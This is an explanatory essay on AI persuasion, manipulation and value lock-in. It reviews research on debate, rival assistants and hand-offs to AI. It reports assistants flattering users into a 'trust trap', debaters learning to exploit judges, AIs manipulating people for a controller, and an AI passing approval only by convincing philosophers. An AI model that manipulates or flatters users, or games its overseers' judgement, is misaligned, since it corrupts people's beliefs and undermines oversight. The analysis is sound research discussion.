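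Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop in ordinary language. They had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Nano play 100 people and an authority they consulted, which knew only what those people believed. The four topics came from a Reddit debating forum and included whether a shrinking population is good for future generations. On every topic, opinions ended up clustered near one extreme. However, the simulated people had instructions about how far to trust the authority, and they received no new evidence from outside the loop. Since the same model played everyone, some of the agreement may also reflect the model's biases.

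For evidence about real people, the researchers analysed 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through another website over about a year. They measured the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages. Variety fell over time in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to GPT-3.5 Turbo. On their main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model. Among the most active 1 per cent of users, all six measures suggested a fall in variety after these switches, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

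Qiu and colleagues say this partially supports their hypothesis, and that they are not certain why variety fell. The drop in variety is weak evidence about values, because people might raise a narrower range of subjects with a chatbot once they have learned what it is good for, even if their values stay just as varied. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) calls the long-run effects of such loops "genuinely unknown", and questions whether any people untouched by AI remain for researchers to compare with everyone else.

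Training may fix part of the problem. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, trained two small language models to recognise when several reports repeat one observation. After eight rounds of repetition, the models' confidence had drifted about 90 per cent less than it did with ordinary training. But the models need a record of where each report came from, which is rarely available in everyday conversation, and the training doesn't stop people from counting the same observation more than once.

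### What else could make values permanent

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that AGI would allow an institution to pursue almost any set of values for millions, and perhaps trillions, of years.

Past rulers could leave written instructions, but those did not cover every new situation. An institution with AGI could instead store its values in a mind, either an AI system or a working copy of a human brain, and ask that mind about each new dilemma. It could keep copies worldwide and use error-correcting codes to prevent small faults from accumulating. The AI systems working for the institution might change as they learned, so it could start a fresh copy of the original mind and ask it whether their decisions were still acceptable. MacAskill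 likens this to asking the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton what the US constitution means, instead of having the Supreme Court interpret it.

The institution could also keep its systems away from any argument that tended to change their values. At the extreme, it could halt philosophy altogether, and values that would not withstand reflection could then survive because nobody reflected on them.

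Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman claim that all this is feasible but leave open how likely it is. They assume that one institution dominates the world and that people learn to build AI that reliably pursues a chosen goal, which nobody yet knows how to do. They are most confident about stability lasting millions of years on Earth, because a civilisation willing to stagnate could achieve it.

Very long lives would remove another source of change. MacAskill imagines Stalin copying his mind in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with the copies. It is unclear how much difference an end to ageing would make on its own. *AGI and Lock-in* cites the economist Bryan Caplan's view that new leaders were by far the biggest cause of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But it also cites Anders Sandberg's analysis, which suggests that the average dictator would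 stay in power only four years longer if he did not age.

Whoever designs new minds could choose their values directly. MacAskill expects most future minds to be AI systems, and thinks people will probably also be able to choose the preferences of their biological children. A dictator who had citizens designed to love the regime would not need to monitor them. Even in a free society, parents and developers might give every new mind the moral views of the day, so those views would no longer die out with the people who held them.

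People might also learn to edit their own preferences. A zealot could make his faith unshakeable, and social pressure might lead ordinary people to do the same with respectable opinions. Persuasion that would normally wear off within a month could then have permanent effects, if the person persuaded edited her preferences in the first week.

A persuader could also determine which values the other technologies made permanent, by winning over the officials who write the institution's constitution, a ruler who will never die, or the engineers who design new minds. MacAskill also suggests that rulers may entrench themselves partly to guard against highly persuasive new ideologies. If so, fear of persuasion could cause lock-in even if nobody had persuaded the public of much.

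### Would the effects wash out?

AGI could help make values permanent by letting a dominant power prevent invasion, the death of leaders, new technology and rebellion, all of which have upset past societies. One objection is that today's changes in values will disappear long before then, because almost nothing in history has stayed the same for long. MacAskill replies that a roulette ball also moves unpredictably until it settles. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman add that a society with a fixed chance each year of entering a state it never leaves will eventually enter one. If that chance is 0.1 per cent a year, the probability is 63 per cent within 1,000 years and 99 per cent within 5,000.

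This is a good reason to expect that some values will eventually last, but they may have little to do with the values someone spreads today. An illustration shows what that depends on. Suppose that a campaign shifts a society's values and then ends, after which the shift fades at a constant rate *d*, while the yearly chance of lock-in is *L*. The share of the shift that we should expect to remain when lock-in happens is

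*L* / (*L* + *d*).

| Time for half the shift to fade | Lock-in chance of 0.1% a year | 1% a year | 5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.04% | 0.4% | 1.8% |
| 25 years | 3.5% | 27% | 64% |
| 100 years | 13% | 59% | 88% |

In the experiments, the effect of a single political conversation with an AI faded in roughly three months, so the effects of such conversations would disappear almost completely. This is an objection to the idea that persuasion could make values permanent, but it is much weaker against a controller who keeps persuading people until lock-in happens, because the effect has no time to fade.

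Such a controller could secure its power in stages, without a plan for the next million years. MacAskill describes a government that can secure its power for 10 years, uses that time to find a way to secure it for another 20, and then uses those 20 years to secure it for 40 more. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". A controller could likewise use persuasion to keep public support until it has better tools for securing its power, and then stop persuading.

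Christiano argued that the most attractive values tend to spread whoever owns the tools. He also thought we should treat changes in values as potentially irreversible, because later people would have no interest in reversing them. If everyone comes to think that grown children owe their parents nothing, nobody will try to restore the lost sense of duty, because nobody will regard it as a loss. Values can still drift back without anyone trying. Christiano expected that many agents would eventually try to make the future good on purpose, which could stop this drift, though he granted that today's changes might have disappeared by then.

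He also compared drift with extinction, and found it hard to justify caring ten times as much about preventing drift as about saving a civilisation from extinction after its values have drifted. To illustrate, suppose an ideal future is worth 1, extinction 0, and a future with drifted values *v*. Preventing drift then gains 1 − *v*, and saving the drifted civilisation gains *v*. The two are equally important if *v* is 0.5. For preventing drift to be ten times as important, *v* would have to be 1/11, or about 9 per cent of the value of an ideal future. That is a harsh judgement of people who might differ from us no more than we differ from people in 1500. Christiano added that even someone who valued the two equally might achieve much more by preventing kinds of drift that people don't endorse.

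Extinction here means the end of all intelligent life that began on Earth, so AI systems replacing humanity and building a civilisation around strange values would count as drift. How low *v* can go therefore depends heavily on whose values drift. Christiano's doubts about the factor of ten are more convincing for values that people spread to other people.

### Technology, competition and designed minds

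Persuasion might have little lasting effect if technology and competition determine which values people end up with. *AGI and Lock-in* gives the example of farming, which brought large numbers of people together, favoured more hierarchical societies, and probably made people more accepting of hierarchy. If AI changes values in a similar way, someone who controls persuasive AI and promotes other values may only delay that change.

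But that pull could weaken. Values affect who wins a competition partly because they affect how people behave. If AI systems can pursue any goal equally well, a society devoted to its ancestors could have factories and armies as efficient as anyone else's. A dominant coalition could also keep its values even if they put it at a slight disadvantage. Once people had invented everything important, new technology would stop changing values. Technology and competition would then have the most influence before lock-in, as persuasion would. They might narrow the choice to a few workable sets of values and leave persuaders to decide among them.

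Someone who could build ten billion minds that agree with them from the start would have little reason to spend years persuading a billion people. If designing minds becomes cheap, persuading existing people may soon be a minor way of shaping the future. A law that perfectly protected people from manipulation would then achieve little unless it also covered the design of new minds.

This limits persuasion's influence to an earlier, though possibly decisive, period. Before anyone can fill the world with designed minds, existing people have to decide who may build them and what those minds should value. Persuasion could affect every part of that decision. It would matter much less if a company or government could make the decision without asking anyone, and the argument would then be mainly about who controls the production of those minds.

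### Would careful reflection correct the mistake?

A more hopeful objection is that people with enough time and good enough AI advisers would eventually work out the right values, whatever they had been taught. MacAskill and Moorhouse disagree, though a surprising number of people who read their drafts expected this even of a dictator. Their argument relies on an earlier essay in which they claim that only a narrow range of likely futures would achieve most of the possible value, so people would have to agree very closely to reach one.

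They don't think present agreement is much evidence of future agreement. Nearly everyone wants health and wealth, but these are useful for almost any purpose. Someone who cares only about pleasure and someone who cares only about people getting what they want can both support hospitals today. With far better technology, their choices may differ much more. The first might fill the world with undifferentiated bliss, which the second would consider nearly worthless.

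Past moral progress does not reassure them either. The spread of liberal values may have been a historical accident, or a product of industrial economies that will not last. People also judge progress by values that came from the same process. Groups that won better treatment mostly did so by demanding it, which the roughly 200 million chickens people slaughter every day cannot do.

If moral realism is true, there is a correct moral view to find, and MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that this makes convergence more likely. But they expect the correct view to seem strange, or even alien, to most people. Some realists think that believing a moral claim automatically gives a person some motivation to act on it. If so, people may avoid learning the truth, much as they avoid lectures about giving to charity. Others think a person can believe a moral claim without being motivated to act on it, in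 which case people may learn the truth and carry on as before.

If anti-realism is true, there are no moral facts for people to converge on. Many anti-realists would say that the right values for someone are those she would hold after some ideal process of reflection. But MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that people would choose different processes. They would differ over how far to trust their first intuitions, which arguments to count as good, and how far they were willing to move from their present values. Even two people who became classical utilitarians would still have to agree on which experiences are best and which kinds of mind produce them most efficiently.

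The anti-realist half of this argument is stronger. The realist half shows only that convergence could fail, and good AI advisers might make a strange moral truth easier to accept. Both halves also depend on people having to converge on a narrow set of values. If agreeing to end misery and leave one another free were enough, people's shared needs might bring them most of the way to agreement.

If MacAskill and Moorhouse are right that the starting point matters, a controller could shape people's final values by influencing how they reflect, without having to dictate those values. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that politicians pick advisers who broadly share their outlook, and think people may do the same with AI. If so, someone whose outlook came from a persuasive system would choose AI advisers that reinforced it.

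They see more hope in partial agreement. A minority, perhaps as small as one in a million, they suppose, could reach the right view and bargain with everyone else. For example, most people might take the Milky Way and leave the other galaxies to the minority, and both sides would get almost everything they wanted. A very successful persuader could prevent such a bargain by converting the last dissenters.

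### Manipulation, open persuasion or neither

The distinction between persuasion and manipulation matters more if values can become permanent. Manipulation wrongs the people it converts and may mislead their children, but later generations have a chance to notice until values become fixed. The methods people use before then therefore matter partly because they affect how likely the permanent values are to be good.

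A value is sound, as the term is used here, if people would still hold it after hearing every relevant argument. A realist can read "sound" as "true". In this invented example, half of the values that controllers promote are sound, and people accept 80 per cent of the sound ones whatever method the controller uses. How often they accept unsound ones depends on the method.

| Before the values became fixed | Unsound values accepted | Share of accepted values that are sound |
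|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | 80% | 50% |
| Open persuasion, one side only | 70% | 53% |
| Open persuasion, both sides | 40% | 67% |
| No persuasion | None | The same as before, since nothing changes |

Manipulation works equally well for any value, so it leaves the share at 50 per cent, and the result is only as good as the controller's choice. Open persuasion lets listeners reject some of the controller's mistakes, provided they hear both sides. If they hear only one side, honest argument does little better than manipulation in this example, though it is more respectful.

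Manipulation that always works would spread all of a controller's mistakes along with its sound values, and if those values became permanent, people could not correct the mistakes later. A controller confident in its own judgement might still prefer manipulation, because if 90 per cent of the values it promotes are sound, it could spread more sound values that way than by argument. But the same confidence would have seemed reasonable to most past rulers whose values we now reject.

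After lock-in, nobody could use the endorsement test to tell these cases apart. Manipulated people may be pleased with their new values, and minds designed to have those values would be pleased from the beginning. Designed minds would also have no earlier values to compare them with. Any check on how values came about has to happen before they become fixed, while some people still disagree.

Making people's current values permanent without persuading anyone avoids manipulation but preserves any errors in those values. If the slave-owning societies of 1800 had made their values permanent, the result would have been terrible even if nobody had been deceived. If the present treatment of chickens is a similar mistake, as MacAskill and Moorhouse think it may be, making today's values permanent would preserve that mistake too.

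### Why blocking all influence can entrench errors

An AI system that shields a person's present values from every challenge is influencing those values, as in the earlier example of the woman's assistant and her view of filial duty. A cautious government might ban AI systems from influencing anyone's values, but the ban would have to cover this shielding too.

In Tomašev and colleagues' model, assistants pull people towards the values they used to hold. The researchers simulated a sudden, drastic change in circumstances that made those values unsuitable. People whose assistants pulled weakly adapted quickly, but those whose assistants pulled five times as hard stayed stuck with unsuitable values. They kept using their assistants heavily because they and the assistants still agreed. The paper calls this a trust trap. Flattery makes it harder to escape, because users don't notice how outdated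 the assistant's picture of them is.

In the model, circumstances determine which values serve people best, so adapting always counts as an improvement. In reality it is not always one, and a society under pressure to accept cruelty might be glad of assistants that held it back. However, a rule against changing values would block abolitionists as well as propagandists.

People may entrench their values by defending themselves against powerful persuasion. A reader of Kokotajlo's post could think of only two lasting defences. One was AI that could distinguish correct arguments from merely persuasive ones. The other was to retreat into a bubble of trusted people and AI systems and block all outside messages. The bubble is much easier to build, but it would also keep out good arguments.

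Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest a compromise in which an institution resists every source of change except a few that people endorse, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. This could protect basic rights without fixing everything else, and might stop a faction from locking in something worse. But a persuader would also know which sources of change to target. If one AI system had formed most voters' opinions, an institution that faithfully followed their votes would be enacting the values of whoever controlled that system.

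## Would it help if many parties held persuasive AI instead of a few?

Voters who get their opinions from one AI system have no independent check on it. A natural precaution is to let voters hear from several systems run by parties who disagree. No single party would then choose the outcome, and each would have a reason to expose the others' mistakes.

### The case for rivals

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, worked out when rivalry would be enough to protect someone. In their model, a user has to choose an action, and several AI systems know things that would help her. Each provider also wants something for itself. She can still do as well as she would with a system devoted to her interests if two conditions hold. Such a system must be able to teach her the best choice, and some weighted average of the providers' goals must match her own:

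*u* ≈ *w*₁*U*₁ + *w*₂*U*₂ + … + *c*.

Here *u* is her score for an outcome, each *U* is a provider's score for it, the weights *w* are not negative, and *c* is a constant.

The paper's example is a doctor taking advice from systems that favour different drug companies. Similarly, suppose the woman whose father can no longer live alone consults systems run by a care-home chain, a home-care agency and a church that urges children to look after their parents. Each provider cares about what suits her family, but adds 3 points to the option it favours.

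| Option | Her score | Care-home chain | Home-care agency | Church |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care home | 4 | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| Paid carers at home | 5 | 5 | 8 | 5 |
| Looking after him herself | 6 | 6 | 6 | 9 |

The providers' scores average 5, 6 and 7, always one more than her own score, so the average matches her goals exactly. This protects her because anything that makes her better off also raises the average, so at least one provider must benefit too. If the others hide a fact that would improve her choice, that provider gains by telling her.

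Without the church, no weighting of the other two ranks looking after him herself first, because both profit from paid care. The number of rivals therefore matters less than whether their biases point in different directions. Competing companies would give users little protection from a political lean that all their models share.

Collina and colleagues found that a mixture of language models' answers matched people's opinions in survey data better than any single model did. But their theorems assume that the user's goals, *u*, are fixed. If the church convinces her that she owes her father care, it changes *u*. Another version of the model assumes that she tries every system and keeps the one that serves her best. Real users can only choose the one that seems best, and since they tend to trust flattering chatbots, competition for customers may reward flattery.

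William MacAskill makes a broader case for spreading power. In a 2026 interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin, he said that any single actor probably has the wrong moral views, and would still have them after reflection. He added that people mostly improve their values by dealing with other people, which a supreme ruler has less need to do.

MacAskill's *How to Make the Future Better*, published by Forethought, also contains an argument for concentration. Suppose a good future requires the right answer to two moral questions. If a different persuader wins the public over on each, and each has a 50 per cent chance of being right, the chance of a good future is 25 per cent. If one persuader wins on both questions, and has a 40 per cent chance of being right about both, the chance is 40 per cent. This argument only works if someone who is right about one question is usually right about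 the other. MacAskill still thinks the best strategies would keep many moral perspectives in power and let them argue or bargain with each other.

### What happens when people hear both sides

In most experiments on AI persuasion, each person talks to only one persuader. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* describes one in which more than 2,300 Americans talked to a chatbot supporting Donald Trump or Kamala Harris in 2024. The pro-Trump chatbot moved Harris voters almost 4 points out of 100 towards him, and the pro-Harris chatbot moved Trump voters about 2.3 points towards her. Chatbots that agreed with the voter had little effect. If everyone had talked to the opposing chatbot, the effects would have partly cancelled out in the national average, but voters on both sides would still have moved.

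*Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) describes a smaller experiment that compared one-sided chatbots with a balanced one. 59 per cent of people changed their opinion after talking to a chatbot that always disagreed with them, compared with 31 per cent for the balanced one. Only 83 people took part, but the difference is what we would expect if opposing arguments partly cancel each other out.

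Two other experiments had AI systems argue against each other on questions with known answers. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked 68 people recruited online to judge claims about COVID-19. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people about unfamiliar science and technology, such as the history of supersonic airliners. Both compared debates, in which two copies of a model argued opposite sides, with sessions in which a single copy argued one side, which was the right one about half the time. People in the COVID-19 experiment judged several claims, and many took part in both kinds of session, while each person in the other experiment took part in only one.

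| Experiment | What people heard | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman, Issaka and colleagues | Two opposing AIs | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman, Issaka and colleagues | One AI | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Two opposing AIs | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | One AI | 51.3% | 48.8% |

A single AI could persuade people in either direction. In the COVID-19 experiment, people gave up a correct answer about half the time when the AI argued against it. After hearing both sides, people changed their answers less often and were more likely to end up right. The opposing arguments partly cancelled out, and their net effect favoured the correct answer.

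Both results call for some caution. Among people sceptical of mainstream views on COVID-19, debate's advantage over a single AI was 4.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, the people who heard a debate started with fewer right answers, so they had more room to improve.

Neither experiment tested questions about values. A debater defending a false claim about an airliner has to work around the evidence, and an opponent can point this out. A debater who denies that children owe their parents care may have no contrary evidence to work around, so rivals might offset each other's influence without bringing anyone closer to the right answer.

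### How rivalry could make things worse

People may listen to only one persuasive system even when rival systems are available. Suppose a country has ten such systems, five of which argue that children owe their parents care and five that they don't. If each person uses only one system, nobody hears both sides, even though each side has the same number of systems.

An assistant can also hide this from its user. Barnes expected people to reward assistants for giving strong arguments for their views and weak versions of opposing arguments. A user might then think she had heard both sides when she had heard only her own side's account of the other. Direct contact with opponents may not fix this, since *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* suggests that people with extreme views may become more entrenched when a chatbot disagrees with them.

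Group members might also become more firmly committed. Wei Dai pointed out that people gain status by showing loyalty to a cause. If a few members asked their AI systems to make their faith unshakeable and won admiration for it, others might copy them to avoid looking half-hearted. Another participant in the discussion replied that causes go in and out of fashion, so someone who wants status should stay able to switch causes. That reasoning would restrain a calculating status-seeker, but Wei Dai was thinking of people who don't look far ahead.

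Competition can also reward the wrong skills. In *The Hunger Game Debate* (2025), AI systems competing in debates became boastful and aggressive. A fair judge reduced this behaviour, while a biased judge encouraged flattery. AI systems competing to persuade the public would be judged by millions of people, many of them biased. Competition also might not produce settled values. In Kunievsky's model, rival elites can keep a public evenly divided.

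Finally, one controller can make its own systems appear to disagree. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) describes an experiment with 480 people in Japan in which a second AI agent raised objections to a persuader's case. As the title indicates, people tended to be persuaded when that agent was. A listener who sees two systems argue and then agree may mistake this for an independent check, even if one company controls both.

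### Personal assistants that screen arguments

People might be safer if they had their own AI system to check what other systems told them. The woman's assistant could check the care-home chain's claims, add the facts it had left out and point out any attempt to frighten her. *Verification Required* (2026) found that AI models good at persuading tended to be poor at judging other models' claims, and vice versa, which suggests that a good screener need not also be a dangerous persuader.

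Barnes thought there was probably a point of no return, after which those who controlled very persuasive systems could take over any effort to certify honest ones. People would need trustworthy assistants before then.

Judging arguments is harder for an assistant than checking facts. Suppose the woman reads an argument that children never asked to be born and therefore owe their parents nothing. No inspection report can settle whether that argument is sound. Wei Dai asked how anyone would train an AI to distinguish philosophy designed to persuade from correct philosophy that happens to be persuasive. Developers can easily ask people whether an argument convinced them, but philosophers don't agree on what makes a philosophical argument correct. An assistant trained on people's reactions would learn what convinces them, even though it is supposed to protect them from AIs that use this skill.

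The other participant suggested that the assistant might not have to judge whether an argument was correct. It could notice that persuasive counterarguments existed and warn its user that she had seen only one side. It could also tell her that the sender might have written a different letter that convinced her of the opposite, and ask if she still wanted to read this one.

Wei Dai answered that people can be persuaded by bad counterarguments too, so nearly every argument would trigger the warning. Suppose half the arguments a person receives are misleading, and the assistant flags 95 per cent of those and 90 per cent of the sound ones. A flag then raises the chance that an argument is misleading from 50 per cent to only 51 per cent. If the assistant flagged just 30 per cent of the sound arguments, a flag would raise that chance to 76 per cent, but Wei Dai says nobody knows how to build the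 ability this requires.

Reading the counterarguments might not be safe either, since the user's own assistant could persuade her of something false. Her friends might stop sending her arguments because they fear her assistant would talk her into the opposite view.

The other participant also expected AI systems to be able to reason about philosophy as people do, and thought the lack of a clear way to check the answers mattered less than Wei Dai supposed. People sometimes expose bad philosophy without a theory of what makes philosophy good, and an AI might learn to do the same. Wei Dai found this plausible, but not certain enough to stop worrying.

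The suggestion about alternative letters seems the most promising reply, because it shifts attention from whether an argument is true to how the sender chose it. Assistants belonging to different people could compare messages and discover, for example, that a sender had told one family that duty is sacred and another that it is a superstition. This would catch a cynical persuader, but not a system that told everyone the same thing because its training had rewarded arguments that sounded right to philosophers. The participant conceded that users would have no protection if their assistant found a bad argument convincing.

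### AI debate

Geoffrey Irving and his colleagues proposed AI debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise systems that know more than they do. Two systems argue opposite sides and a person picks the winner. They hoped honesty would be the best strategy because refuting a lie is easier than sustaining one. People following a public debate between AI systems would also hear the other side without having to look for it.

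Debate seems to work best when the debaters can point to something that settles the question. Carro and colleagues review earlier experiments in which debate helped judges when the debaters could quote from a text the judges could not see. Without such an advantage, debate was not consistently better than letting the judges answer directly. A hidden text would not help the sisters who agree on every fact about their father's illness but disagree about their duty.

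If judges make the same mistakes repeatedly, debaters can learn to exploit those mistakes. Training both sides to win would then produce two skilled manipulators. Larger panels of judges might help, because people's mistakes may differ. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, combining several people's votes and giving confident votes more weight raised accuracy from 46 to 65 per cent. Letting people discuss the debate with each other added nothing.

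People may prefer to let their assistants watch the debates for them, but AI judges gained less from debate. Carro and colleagues used models weaker than the debaters as judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85 to 90 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85 to 79 per cent, though that drop could be due to chance. The organiser also has some control over the outcome by choosing the question. For example, a debate about which care home to choose leaves out whether the woman should look after her father herself.

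### Training systems to explain without training them to persuade

Barnes wanted developers to make it easier to train a system to explain things correctly, since training it to persuade takes much less effort. A developer can ask any rater whether an answer was convincing, but needs an expert to find out whether it was right. Developers could have a system argue about questions with known answers and penalise it each time it convinces a rater of a wrong answer. The system might then learn to be convincing only when it is right.

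However, explanation and persuasion may be hard to separate. *Just the Facts* (2026) tested what makes AI systems effective at talking people out of conspiracy theories. Telling the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterarguments weakened its effect. No other change, such as halving the length of its replies, made a credible difference. A system trained to give clear and accurate reasons will therefore probably be persuasive, and its controller can still choose which reasons it gives.

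The method also faces Wei Dai's challenge when applied to values. A developer can penalise a system for convincing people that a false date is correct, but to do the same for moral conclusions, the developer would first have to decide which ones count as false. The training might still teach a general habit of honesty that carries over to moral questions, but nobody has shown that it would.

### Limits on persuasive uses

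Governments and companies could restrict persuasion itself, such as by banning AI companions from making users feel guilty or requiring AI systems to disclose that they are trying to persuade. Legal bans on manipulation already exist but are hard to enforce. Disclosure may achieve little in some settings. In *Just the Facts*, telling people that the AI would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken its effect, though a short notice about selective information did weaken the effect in Orchinik and Rand's experiments.

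A wider ban would need exceptions for public information, and someone would have to decide what qualifies. Barnes imagined technology companies responding to false posts with automatic corrections, then improving the corrections by measuring how many people they convinced. This would create a powerful persuasion system that promoted whatever experts and officials believed. A ban that exempted such a system would reduce the number of persuaders but leave the most powerful one in place.

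The restrictions would also favour some people over others. Christiano noted that limits on buying advertisements or shouting people down would hurt those with the most money or the catchiest views. Those people would have a reason to use their advantages before the limits took effect, so announcing the limits in advance might start the contest they were meant to prevent.

A milder option is to give people information about the persuaders. Forethought suggests an independent agency that would rate AI models by whether they help users form accurate beliefs and make good decisions, and mark them down for true but misleading statements. People would still be free to choose any assistant, including one that flatters them.

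### Keeping deliberation apart from competition

The remedies so far try to make persuasion fairer, whereas Christiano proposes to stop competition from deciding what people value. He distinguishes deliberation, where people work out what they want and settle their disagreements, from competition, which includes making money, running campaigns and fighting wars. Competition pushes people towards whatever ideas help them win, and he expects AI to speed up competition.

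People could pause all competition until they had finished deliberating, but this would mean halting any economic development that might give someone an advantage. Christiano suggests "decoupling" deliberation from competition instead. Each person or group would have an AI system that earned money, provided protection and gathered influence on their behalf. Meanwhile, the people would take years to reflect, and then tell their systems what to do with the resources. Their decisions would not depend much on who had been winning, as long as the AI systems reliably served them.

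Persuasion is the weak point because it is part of both deliberation and competition. People need to talk to each other to learn and to reach agreement, but the same conversations let them manipulate one another. Christiano considers having groups reflect separately for a long time, or agree early on not to manipulate each other. Groups that reflected separately could not learn from each other, and they might not trust each other when they met again. He expects all this to be messy and does not think deliberation can be completely separated from competition.

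Wei Dai raised a different problem, which is that competition may have kept deliberation sound. In his account, European habits of reasoning spread largely because societies that lacked them were conquered, or adopted them to avoid conquest or catch up. People also express beliefs to show loyalty or intelligence, so without outside pressure their standards of argument might drift like fashions in clothes. Christiano shares some of this worry. A community with terrible habits of reasoning would normally lose out to others, but decoupling would let it keep its resources.

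Wei Dai and Christiano disagreed about how much of the future's potential value is at stake. Wei Dai thought that failures of deliberation would probably destroy more than half of it. Christiano guessed that about 10 per cent would be lost to mistakes that the wisest people alive could avoid, and another 10 per cent to harder ones. He thought competition might halve the first loss but would do little to reduce the second.

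Wei Dai's objection is stronger for beliefs than for values. A society that is wrong about engineering will build worse bridges than its rivals, but one that is wrong about what children owe their parents may still compete well. Losing competition as a check on errors would therefore harm people's values less than their understanding of the world. Some competition could also continue safely, such as Christiano's example of states competing to be good places to live.

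### What an AI should do about its users' values

None of these remedies settles how a developer's own system should answer the woman when she asks if she would be a bad daughter. A system that talks to hundreds of millions of people needs some general policy, even if the policy is to say as little as possible about values.

A neutral system would explain several views of family duty and let her choose. This respects her judgement, and people who disagree about morality can all accept it to some extent. It reduces the developer's control but does not remove it, because someone still has to decide which views to include. If businesses and users could override the neutral default, as OpenAI's rules allow, some control would pass to them and some to whatever had already shaped the user's values.

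MacAskill prefers something between an obedient tool and an AI with its own moral agenda. In his interview with Wiblin, he compared a fully obedient AI to a hammer, which can hit a head as well as a nail. He would give AI systems some prosocial drives, meaning a concern for other people and society that hardly anyone would dispute, and have them help users reflect on their values. Such an assistant might ask the woman what her father wants and how she expects to feel about her decision in ten years, but it would not tell her that children must look after their parents.

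Forethought's essay gives a reason to encourage reflection instead of particular values. An AI with a slightly mistaken way of thinking about morality might correct itself, whereas one with slightly mistaken values would probably try to preserve them. The same could be true of its users. The essay also argues that a president is better off with advisers of good character than with yes-men.

Wiblin objected that many people would find it creepy for an AI to weigh their requests against a plan to make them better people, especially if they disliked its makers' values. MacAskill defends some nudges as better for people by their own standards, once they have reflected. This is a form of the endorsement test, so it shares the problem that a nudge may produce the approval that later seems to justify it. Views that hardly anyone disputes can also be wrong. An assistant built on the shared attitudes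 of a slave-owning society might have encouraged kindness to slaves without questioning slavery.

The developer would have more control under MacAskill's policy than under neutrality, because it would choose the prosocial drives and the questions that prompt reflection. MacAskill acknowledged that a handful of companies now make such choices, and Wiblin added that a handful of people inside those companies may be making them. Several countries could spread this control by writing the rules for a shared AI system together. MacAskill expects such a group to be less likely than a single government to make the system loyal to one leader.

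In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) goes much further, arguing that people should eventually let AI systems make most high-stakes decisions because such systems could be more virtuous, more intelligent and faster than any human leader. The systems should also be willing to change their values in response to moral arguments. They might discover moral truths, if there are any. Otherwise, they could act like a parliament of the views that people would reach after ideal reflection. For instance, a moral theory that half of people would end up supporting would get half of the votes.

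The blogger does not want this to happen until AI systems have no hidden aims, hold coherent preferences, show great intelligence and philosophical ability, and have proved themselves on less important decisions. They must also be unwilling to lock in their current values. The post estimates that a world run on a good moral compromise would have less than a tenth of the value of an ideal one, and that a world left to develop without guidance would have less than a tenth of that. On these guesses, the unguided world would have under 1 per cent of the ideal world's value, which makes the case for handing over look overwhelming. Someone who thinks ordinary human societies can achieve much of what matters would have far less reason to take the risk.

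Handing decisions to AI systems would make persuading the public less important. Bentham's Bulldog doubts that people would believe AI systems about surprising moral truths, or act on those truths if they did, and so would give the systems the power to act. The systems would then control any remaining persuasion, and the people who trained and approved them would be the last humans to have a say in the systems' values.

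Wei Dai's challenge is most serious when people have to approve an AI. The post suggests asking professional philosophers whether the AI is better at philosophy than the best humans, but an AI that was merely very good at convincing philosophers would pass that test. People would also have to agree to give up power, and they would probably discuss that decision with the AI systems that would receive it.
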